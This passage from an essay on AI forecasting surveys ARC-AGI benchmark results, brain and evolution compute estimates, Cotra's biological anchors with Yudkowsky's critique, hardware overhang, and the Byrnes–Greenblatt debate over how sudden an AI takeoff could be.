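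The results support parts of both positions. In a 2025 talk, Chollet said that base language models had grown roughly 50,000-fold since 2019, while their scores on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, had risen from 0% to about 10%. Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning, came next, and by 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits at its launch in March 2025 to above 80% in February 2026. If reasoning models count as more of the same, Chollet was wrong. If they count as a new learning method, he was right that pretraining alone would not be enough, but the missing method arrived within a few years.

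ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (revised April 2026) gives 0.5% as the best score of any leading model at the launch in March. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). Writers can no longer reasonably cite these games as something current systems can't do. However, the games test learning within a single session, so a system can succeed at them without the lasting kind of learning that a person does on the job.

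GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and manages its memory. The 37-point difference therefore came from neither training compute nor a new training method.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) calls a benchmark gain "not self-explanatory" for related reasons. A new method may have raised the ceiling, the model may have moved faster toward the old ceiling, or the measurement may have changed. A new model usually differs from the last one in pretraining compute, practice compute, data, training method and inference compute. To separate compute from method, a developer would have to train with the old method on the new compute budget and with the new method on the old one, as Fichte and colleagues did with solvers and computers. At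 the largest scale, each of those training runs costs about as much as training a leading model.

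## What the brain and evolution show about the algorithm needed

People who expect researchers to find the algorithm for human-level AI soon often point to the brain, which already runs such an algorithm, and to evolution, which produced the brain without a designer. Unlike the price of processors, both are evidence about algorithms, but they are much better evidence that a suitable algorithm exists than that anyone will find it soon.

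The human brain reaches its adult intelligence on about 20 watts of power and a few decades of experience. Unless it does something that no computer can imitate, an algorithm exists that could do the same. Language models' need for trillions of training tokens would then be a weakness of current learning algorithms, not a requirement of intelligence.

The comparison leaves out what a child inherits. Evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, so an adult's knowledge doesn't come from experience alone. But the inheritance is small. Moravec (1998) points out in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons individually. Whatever the genome contributes, including the learning algorithm, fits in about a gigabyte. A program of that size is easy to store, but nobody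 could find it by trying every possible program, because that search is already hopeless at 800 bits.

The brain's existence doesn't show when people will discover the algorithm. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) accepts that brains prove the problem solvable and that people will probably solve it eventually, but he thinks almost nobody can predict when such inventions will arrive. He notes that some people thought powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away, and that others expected them decades too early.

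The brain also doesn't show that its algorithm suits digital hardware. It stores long-term memories where it computes, whereas an ordinary computer has to move data between memory and processor. A method that runs efficiently in the brain could therefore run inefficiently on a chip. The reverse is also possible, since chips are faster and more exact than neurons.

### How much a brain computes

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second, the 100 million MIPS in his forecasts. In the 1980s, Moravec had scaled up by the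 number of neurons instead and got 10^13 instructions per second.

The most thorough estimate since then is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered four methods:

- Add up the FLOP needed to model the brain's mechanisms. For example, 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) that each pass on one signal a second, at 10 FLOP per signal, come to 10^15 FLOP per second.
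- Scale up from a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, as Moravec did.
- Calculate an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit.
- Use the rate at which the brain's parts exchange information as a guide to its capacity. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly.

He gave most weight to the first method and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

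Computers that powerful already existed. In 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 did 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku did about 4 × 10^17. Japan's earlier K computer had reached 10^16 by 2012. Moravec's 1988 book predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive around the same date. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had argued in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when human labor is cheap. That explains why nobody tried, but it doesn't show that anyone would have known what program to run.

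The worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, illustrates the problem better. Biologists have had a map of the connections between these neurons since 1986. A fairly realistic model of a neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a phone could simulate all 302. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of conditions. The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how the neurons change with experience.

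Even complete measurements of the brain might not be enough to reveal its algorithm. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. With these methods they found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

Carlsmith's figures also cover only inference, and training takes far more computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

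### Repeating evolution on a computer

Moravec also argued from evolution. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought that animal intelligence should likewise give engineers "great confidence" of success "in short order". But people had watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reconstruct a version of the argument that does give a reason to expect success soon. It relies on genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate programs, make altered copies and discard those that score badly:

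1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat the relevant part of evolution's search.
4. So before long, genetic algorithms will produce human-level intelligence.

"Not hard" here means that evolution would usually succeed on a planet with life. The argument assumes almost nothing about human insight, so it is the purest case of replacing algorithms with compute.

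Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat evolution from the number of neurons that have been subject to natural selection. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10^24 in total, and all other animals might raise this to 10^25. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Simulating one neuron for one second takes from a few FLOP, in models that treat groups of neurons as one unit, to about ten billion, in very detailed models.

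They give a total of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, sustained for a year, though their own figures multiply to about 10^34 at the low end. At the time, ordinary computers became ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would raise the K computer's speed from 10^16 to 10^31 FLOP per second, barely reaching the bottom of the published range.

Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Selection also often works against intelligence, because large brains use energy and mature slowly. People could also give their candidates a series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings in computing power could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for all anyone knows. However, their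 total leaves out the computing power needed to simulate a world for the creatures to live in. They doubt that the savings would be large enough to make the argument work. In any case, the savings would come from a better search algorithm, so the argument would again depend on the assumption about human insight.

The other version of the argument, which doesn't involve the simulation, is only that if evolution could solve the problem without extraordinary luck, it can't be extremely difficult for engineers. As Shulman and Bostrom note, this requires a separate reason to think that engineers are good at such problems. Someone confident enough in their ability doesn't need the evidence from evolution.

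### Would we see it if evolution had been lucky?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Our existence does not seem to support this assumption, because of an observation selection effect, in which only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe the outcome. Even if only one planet with life in 10^1000 ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would still find that evolution had produced them.

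The strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower.

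Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random one of the observers who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails, one person in a hundred is. If you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more observers, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. This cancels the hundredfold evidence for heads from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

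The Self-Indication Assumption nearly removes the objection when applied to evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so our existence is overwhelming evidence against the one-in-10^1000 case. Shulman and Bostrom find this conclusion suspiciously strong, because it would hold despite almost any contrary finding in biology. Under the same assumption, anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are.

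Under the Self-Sampling Assumption the objection stands, and the details of biology matter. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestry, not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

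This evidence is incomplete about both the origin of nervous systems and the step to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so their origin may have been a fluke. Human-level intelligence has also evolved only once, although the first species to reach it may have prevented others from following. The algorithms in an octopus or a crow may also be impossible to extend to that level, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general reasoner.

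The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence didn't require very many hard steps, meaning steps that would typically take longer than a planet's lifetime. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. An easy lock still takes its usual short time. But a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years both take about a third of an hour or less in the successful runs, because slower attempts run out of time. The time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gap between hard locks. Earth may stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so the hard steps in our history were probably about that far apart, and there can't have been very many. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets like ours would have produced intelligence this early.

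The same model makes it very likely that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and if there was one, it was very lucky. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. But even if intelligence was not hard to evolve in this sense, evolving it could still have taken a search across 10^25 neurons for a billion years. Their answer to the objection therefore supports the view that AI is feasible but is little evidence about when it will arrive.

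### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to turn such comparisons into a forecast by estimating how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody can measure this in advance, so she used several quantities from biology as stand-ins, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

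The blogger Scott Alexander explains Cotra's central calculation in *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). The trained model has 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, and each contributes about 10 FLOP per second, so the model needs about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. Cotra extrapolated from past machine-learning projects that training it would take *H* × 10^30 FLOP, where *H* is the horizon, the time in seconds before the learner finds out how well an action worked. The horizon is about a second for a slot machine and may be ten years for founding a company.

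| Anchor | Assumption about the learning algorithm | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | Learns as efficiently as a growing brain | 10^24 FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of a second | Present methods keep working at that size, with immediate feedback | 10^30 FLOP |
| The same, horizon of a day | The same, with daily feedback | 10^35 FLOP |
| The same, horizon of a year | The same, with yearly feedback | 3 × 10^37 FLOP |
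| Evolution | Nothing better than a search as large as natural selection | 10^41 FLOP |

Cotra also considered a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Training it would take an amount of computing power between those needed for the brain-sized networks.

Hardware prices are the same in every row of the table, but the costs differ by a factor of 10^17 because the rows assume different learning algorithms. Moravec's forecasts also contained an assumption about the algorithm, but Cotra stated hers in FLOP, so critics could dispute it. Her weighted average gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

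Cotra also had to assume how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress of about 30% a year, because researchers can directly optimize for a standard image test but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any of the other three main parts of her model.

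### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues first with Moravec and later with Open Philanthropy. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on the compute available, on how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and on how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI becomes possible when

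*C*(*t*) ≥ *F*(*K*(*t*)),

where *C* is the compute available at time *t*, *K* is the state of knowledge, and *F* gives the compute needed with that knowledge. Hardware trends describe *C*. Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about *F*, and being ignorant of it is enough to invalidate the forecast. The brain's compute is no substitute, because it is the cost of one particular design that researchers don't know how to build. With less knowledge than that design embodies they might need far more compute, and with better knowledge far less.

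He is confident that far less is possible. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so whatever a brain does in half a second takes at most about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing enormous numbers of things at once. A processor can do a billion steps in sequence, and some tasks take much less computation that way. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit, so evolution has clearly not perfected it.

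The engineer Jacob Cannell disputes both points in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023). He argues that practical chips also have to work in parallel, because running one step at a time leaves most of their billions of transistors idle. The AI systems that succeeded are, like the brain, shallow and highly parallel networks. He also replies that the thermodynamic limit applies to exotic reversible computers, which would have to be larger, slower or more fragile. Energy per operation also doesn't determine how many operations a thought requires. Cannell believes that evolution explored many possible designs and kept arriving at similar ones, so a design that is better by many orders of magnitude probably doesn't exist or is very hard to find. His evidence makes an algorithm that needs far less computing power less likely, but it comes only from designs that evolution and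 current researchers have tried.

Cotra's defenders replied differently, arguing that her estimate works as a soft upper bound. It assumes that training a brain-sized network would probably produce AI if nothing better turned up first, not that AI will actually be built this way. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, but such a bound can't support a forecast that AI will arrive in a particular decade. It also depends on present methods continuing to work at a scale where nobody has tried them.

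GPT-4 provides a rough test of the lifetime anchor. Cannell estimates that a human lifetime takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and that GPT-4's training took perhaps 10^25. GPT-4 fell far short of the full range of a person's abilities, so a lifetime's worth of compute was not enough for OpenAI's learning algorithm to produce them. Cannell points out that the brain reads and writes memory much more than GPT-4's training did, which may explain part of the shortfall. But he also says that architecture and algorithms determine whether 10^25 FLOP produce an AI, a weather simulation or noise.

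### The parameter that was wrong

Six years after the report, forecasters mostly expected human-level AI well before the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Drawing on an analysis by John Crox with data from Epoch AI, it finds that Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of compute fairly well, but that algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the predicted 30%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the predicted 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic error accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

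GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and a brain-sized network with a horizon of a day would take 10^35. Closing that gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take nearly 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth per year. At 10.7-fold, it would take less than 12, which moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Cotra's full model gave a later date because it also included anchors that required more compute and allowed growth to slow. Even if she had used the 68% figure from Hernandez and Brown unchanged, closing the gap would still have taken about 18 years. Crox's own recalculation used a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which added AI's help with AI research. With Epoch's numbers, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

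Alexander thinks the image-classification figure misled Cotra because matching AlexNet was an easy task, where researchers had already made most of the available gains. Two earlier critics had noticed problems with her estimate of algorithmic progress. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that it relied on one paper about image classifiers, though the blogger's main complaint was that her forecast depended on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that progress would be faster and objected that she had used a single value instead of a range.

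Hobbhahn's objection also applies to the corrected model. With the same growth in hardware, the crossing would come in about 2036 given a 1.5-fold yearly gain, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, and in about 2028 given a tenfold yearly gain, Ho's later best guess. Much of the measured gain came from better data and from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute, so it may not continue if data or compute runs short.

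A one-year horizon is 7.5 orders of magnitude longer than a one-second horizon, and compute takes 7 years to grow by that much at the faster rate and 13 at the slower. Alexander nonetheless says that the choice of horizon matters little compared with the growth rate. He thinks the anchors that required little compute and those that required a lot roughly cancelled out, leaving the average near the most plausible anchor, though he admits this may have been luck. He also says that correcting one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to what forecasters believed in 2026. Nobody has yet observed how much compute human-level AI takes, so the correction improves the estimate of how fast the industry is moving but doesn't confirm how much compute it needs.

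Alexander understood Yudkowsky to expect a new paradigm that would make such calculations irrelevant, and judges that none had appeared by February 2026. He doesn't count reasoning models as one, though people can reasonably disagree. Yudkowsky had also argued that if the current approach were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first, so AI would come sooner than Cotra's median either way. Alexander thinks this part was basically right.

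### One learning algorithm or many evolved parts

How hard the brain's algorithm is to find depends partly on how many separate things there are to discover. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for tasks such as recognizing faces, finding food and choosing mates. In their view, learning mostly adjusts these programs and supplies them with data. The opposing view is that one general learning algorithm builds nearly all of the brain's abilities from experience. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) defends this view and traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has much the same structure everywhere.

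The best-known evidence for a single algorithm comes from ferrets. In a study published in 2000, researchers redirected the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. The genome is also too small to hold detailed designs of large circuits, which is further evidence for a single algorithm.

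Nearly every brain has the same regions in the same places, doing the same jobs, which is evidence that the brain has many specialized parts. A single learning algorithm might also produce this pattern if each region always receives the same kind of input. But the rewired ferrets' poorer sight could reflect some inborn specialization, although Cannell suggests that the crude surgery may be to blame. The rewiring experiments also provide little evidence about abilities such as language, which ferrets lack.

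If the mind consists of many programs, each with its own design problem, researchers have to reproduce them all. More compute helps them test each design, but finding one doesn't give them the next, so progress should be gradual. If the mind runs on one algorithm, a single discovery might be enough, given sufficient data and compute, and some writers therefore predict a sudden takeoff. The date would still be uncertain, because a single discovery can take a century if there are no useful steps on the way, while a hundred small ones can come quickly when many people work on them in parallel.

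Engineers may also be able to replace inborn parts with training. Even if evolution gave humans a face-recognition program, a general learner can acquire the same skill from millions of labelled photographs, far more than a child needs. The success of neural networks since 2012 shows that this often works, so the difference between the two views matters less for AI than for psychology. Cannell also notes that many different learning algorithms develop features like those of the visual cortex when they train on suitable images. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an algorithm that works, but researchers can't tell from the resemblance whether they have found the one the brain uses.

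Cannell describes the brain as a universal learner, but he still divides it into six main systems, including the cortex, a memory system, a reward system and a central controller that routes information between regions. A researcher who worked out how the cortex learns would still need to know what rewards to give it and what mechanism should choose which skill to use at a given time. On this view, the number of major discoveries needed may be closer to six than to one or several hundred.

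## Hardware overhang and how sudden a takeoff would be

Hardware overhang is the existing hardware beyond what a newly found algorithm needs to run one human-level system. Chipmakers keep improving hardware while researchers look for the missing algorithms, so a long search leaves a large stock of computers ready to run them. With a large overhang, the discoverers could go from one human-level system to thousands or millions almost at once. A shortage of good algorithms would then delay the takeoff but also make it more sudden.

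### Early and gentle, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg presented this as a dilemma in their 2010 talk. In Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. More hardware makes a running AI more effective, because it can think faster, think better or exist in more copies.
2. Suppose hardware is the limit. Researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it, on one of the largest computers of the day. They will have little computing power left for further copies, so an intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware does.
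3. Suppose software is the limit. Hardware keeps improving after it passes the human level. When researchers finally have the program, they can immediately run many copies of it, or very fast or large versions.
4. An optimist about software should therefore expect an early, gentle takeoff, and a pessimist a late, sharp one.

Sandberg adds that it seems hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, hardware may be fast enough to run AI at far above human speed by the time the software exists.

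Suppose a data centre performs 10^21 FLOP per second. If the first human-level system needs 10^20, the data centre can run ten copies. If the system needs only 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the data centre can run a million copies, 100,000 times as many. A delay in building the system could produce a surplus of the same size, because computing power would keep growing in the meantime. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, it grows 100,000-fold in about 33 years. If budgets rise too and total compute grows fourfold a year, the same growth takes a little over 8 years.

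The example counts arithmetic but not memory. At Cotra's ratio of parameters to computing speed, each copy has 10^14 parameters, which take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. A million copies could share one stored set of parameters, as the users of a language model do now. But if each copy learned on the job by changing all its parameters, the copies would need 100 million terabytes in total. The example also assumes that chips never wait for data. If they wait nine-tenths of the time, the data centre runs only 100,000 copies.

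Extra copies may also be worth much less than the first ones. If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a 100,000-fold increase in copies, from ten to a million, multiplies output by only about 316. And if AI research has the bottleneck that Shulman and Sandberg suspected, extra copies won't speed it up much more than extra people do, although faster copies might.

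In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses at a better mix. He measures quality in standard deviations (SD) of skill within a human profession, where one SD above the median is about the 84th percentile and two is the 98th. He estimates that once AI matches top humans, each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency could together provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and an extra 1.2 SD of skill. The drop from 10^20 to 10^15 amounts to five such gains, which would take the data centre from ten copies to about 2,400, each three times as fast and 6 SD more skilled. Greenblatt calls the post speculative and says the 1.2 has "huge error bars".

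### When the dilemma fails

An early takeoff could be sharp too, because training a system takes far more compute than running it. Suppose the first human-level system takes 10^27 FLOP to train. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs machines that do about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second. When training ends, the same machines can run more than 100,000 copies of a system that needs 10^15 FLOP per second, so the overhang is large even though hardware was the limit.

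A late takeoff could also be smooth, because its suddenness depends more on how far the compute requirement falls at the end than on the date. In Yudkowsky's notation from the debate over Cotra's forecast, AI becomes possible when *C*, the compute available, reaches *F*, the compute needed with current knowledge. If *F* falls a little at a time, the two are nearly equal when they first meet, and there is almost no surplus for running the system. One discovery that cuts *F* by a factor of 100,000 could create the overhang in the example overnight. Twenty discoveries that each cut it by a factor of 1.8 would have about the same total effect, but the first human-level system would still use more than half of the available compute.

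### Byrnes's case for one large step

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects AI modelled on the brain, believes that such a step is coming. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. People with the same brain design as their ancestors on the African savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. People can also learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project to adapt their brains first. He expects an AI with the right algorithm to learn new jobs in the same way.

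He estimates that training a human-level system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, or one-fiftieth of Cotra's anchor for a human lifetime. A single gaming processor might be enough, but he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia processors that each do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, ten H100s would finish the training in a little over three weeks. He doesn't defend the compute estimate in this essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes.

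Byrnes's most unusual estimate is that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the new method's first impressive results from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known takeoff scenario, has millions of person-years between the same two points. Byrnes thinks getting from one to the other would take at most two years, and possibly less than a week if a single training run covers the whole distance. This would not require AI to improve itself, though self-improvement could shorten the final stage.

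He bases this on how he thinks the two kinds of system learn. A language model imitates human text, which gives it many human abilities quickly but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system has to develop human understanding by itself. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do so. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like system from reaching superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so most of the difficulties would be solved by the time it did anything impressive.

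This conclusion depends partly on how Byrnes defines "impressive". The new method has to do something that language models can't, and language models keep improving, so a rival must come ever closer to superintelligence before anyone outside its small field notices it. The interval between notice and superintelligence could therefore be short even if the method developed gradually over a long time, with few people following it.

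Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away but says that nobody knows. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years will last at least *t* more with probability *a*/(*a* + *t*). Transformers have gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the rule gives a 25% chance of one within three more years. It gives the same chance of a change as large as deep learning itself within about five years. The rule uses no information about the research, but it is a useful warning against assuming that another breakthrough would take several decades.

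### Weaker and more expensive versions

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt answers that researchers will have a weaker version of the new method before they have the full one. They will probably run it at enormous scale first, since buying more compute is often quicker than finding the most efficient algorithm. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research with a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. He suggests that the method might at first need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that reducing this to the human level would take a while.

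The history of language models gives this reply some support. Greenblatt says their core could be explained in 30 pages, but reaching the present systems still took years of work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that some advances are equivalent to having 10 to 50 or more times as much compute, but only for developers with large computing budgets. A small group could have such an algorithm and benefit little from it. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the usual story of many small improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks the reason is that language models rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like system would not.

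Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, disputes the idea that speed, scale and copying will carry AI quickly past the human level. He argues that developers can use all of these earlier, to make up for whatever the AI still does badly. AI would then reach human performance with these advantages already in use, so they could not provide a sudden boost afterwards. Byrnes answers that a slow takeoff would still require something to hold progress back. It would have to let the method produce impressive results while keeping it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would do both.

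One commenter suggests that because evolution improves brains by small changes, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own. If there are 20, researchers might reach roughly human-level AI with some of them and need years to find the rest. Another commenter replies that engineers who copy a modern steam engine part by part may get nothing that runs until the last part is in place, even though the engine developed from simpler ones that worked. Both can be right, because how suddenly AI improves depends on the order in which researchers find the parts.

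Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones. Even if brains don't learn mainly by imitation, engineers could add 10^26 FLOP of training on the best human data and get useful results from an immature version. Byrnes thinks adding this training would do harm. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat his words would hinder her learning. He adds that developers already use the brain's other known techniques wherever they help.

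Reasoning models, the clearest recent case of a new training method, fit Greenblatt's account better than Byrnes's. Developers produced them by adding reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from human text. Byrnes can answer that he never meant this kind of algorithm.

### How fast Go programs passed the human range

Byrnes's model for the new method is AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond it took very little extra work. Greenblatt checked this against the published training curve of AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program's Elo rating (a measure of strength based on game results) rose from 2400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human player, to 4000, somewhat above the best.

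Forty hours is 2.7 times fifteen, so the program crossed this range with less than three times the compute. If 100,000 to a million people play Go seriously, the rise is about 1.9 SD, which implies about 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt discounts this figure because progress within one training run can look too fast. Developers usually shrink the adjustments toward the end of training, which improves results with little extra compute, and a model of one fixed size is not ideal for every amount of compute. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He settles on 2 to 4 SD for Go and expects about 1.2 SD for AI in general, partly because GPT-4 scored roughly 1 SD above GPT-3.5 on human exams with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

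A skilled player is about 2 SD above the median, and Greenblatt puts strongly superhuman play at 7.5 SD. The compute needed to climb those 5.5 SD depends heavily on the rate:

| Gain for each tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute for 5.5 SD |
|---|---|
| 4 SD | 24 times |
| 2 SD | 560 times |
| 1.2 SD | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt's rounded range for Go is 30 to 300 times as much compute. Whether any of these factors implies a slow takeoff, and so whether the Go figures favour Byrnes or Greenblatt, depends on how much compute the first skilled version needs. If the new method becomes skilled on ten processors, its owner can get 300 times as much compute by renting 3,000, and even 38,000 times as much would fit into a few of the largest data centres. If it first becomes skilled on the largest cluster in the world, gaining another factor of 300 would require years of construction or better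 algorithms.

Greenblatt notes that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and that earlier Go programs did well by using human games and rules of thumb. AlphaGo Zero crossed the range in a day because its designers had already found the algorithm. Byrnes compares today's language models to those earlier Go programs, and his new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that this comparison implies language models will first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new paradigm will then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. This would still be a fast takeoff, but it would not start in a small project with little hardware.

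### Jumps in past technologies

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that people could have made years earlier. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, tried to measure how rare such jumps are. It expressed each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year and a new device reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

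The group examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly jumped ahead of a trend by more than a century of progress, and 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. These rates are roughly an upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies. Under its assumption that a stricter test would accept a third of them, the rate falls to 8%.

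Many of the trends run for centuries, so the yearly rate is much lower. On average a trend had 0.001 large, clear breaks a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. Computer chess, the closest match to AI, had no break equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had no such break when AlexNet appeared, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

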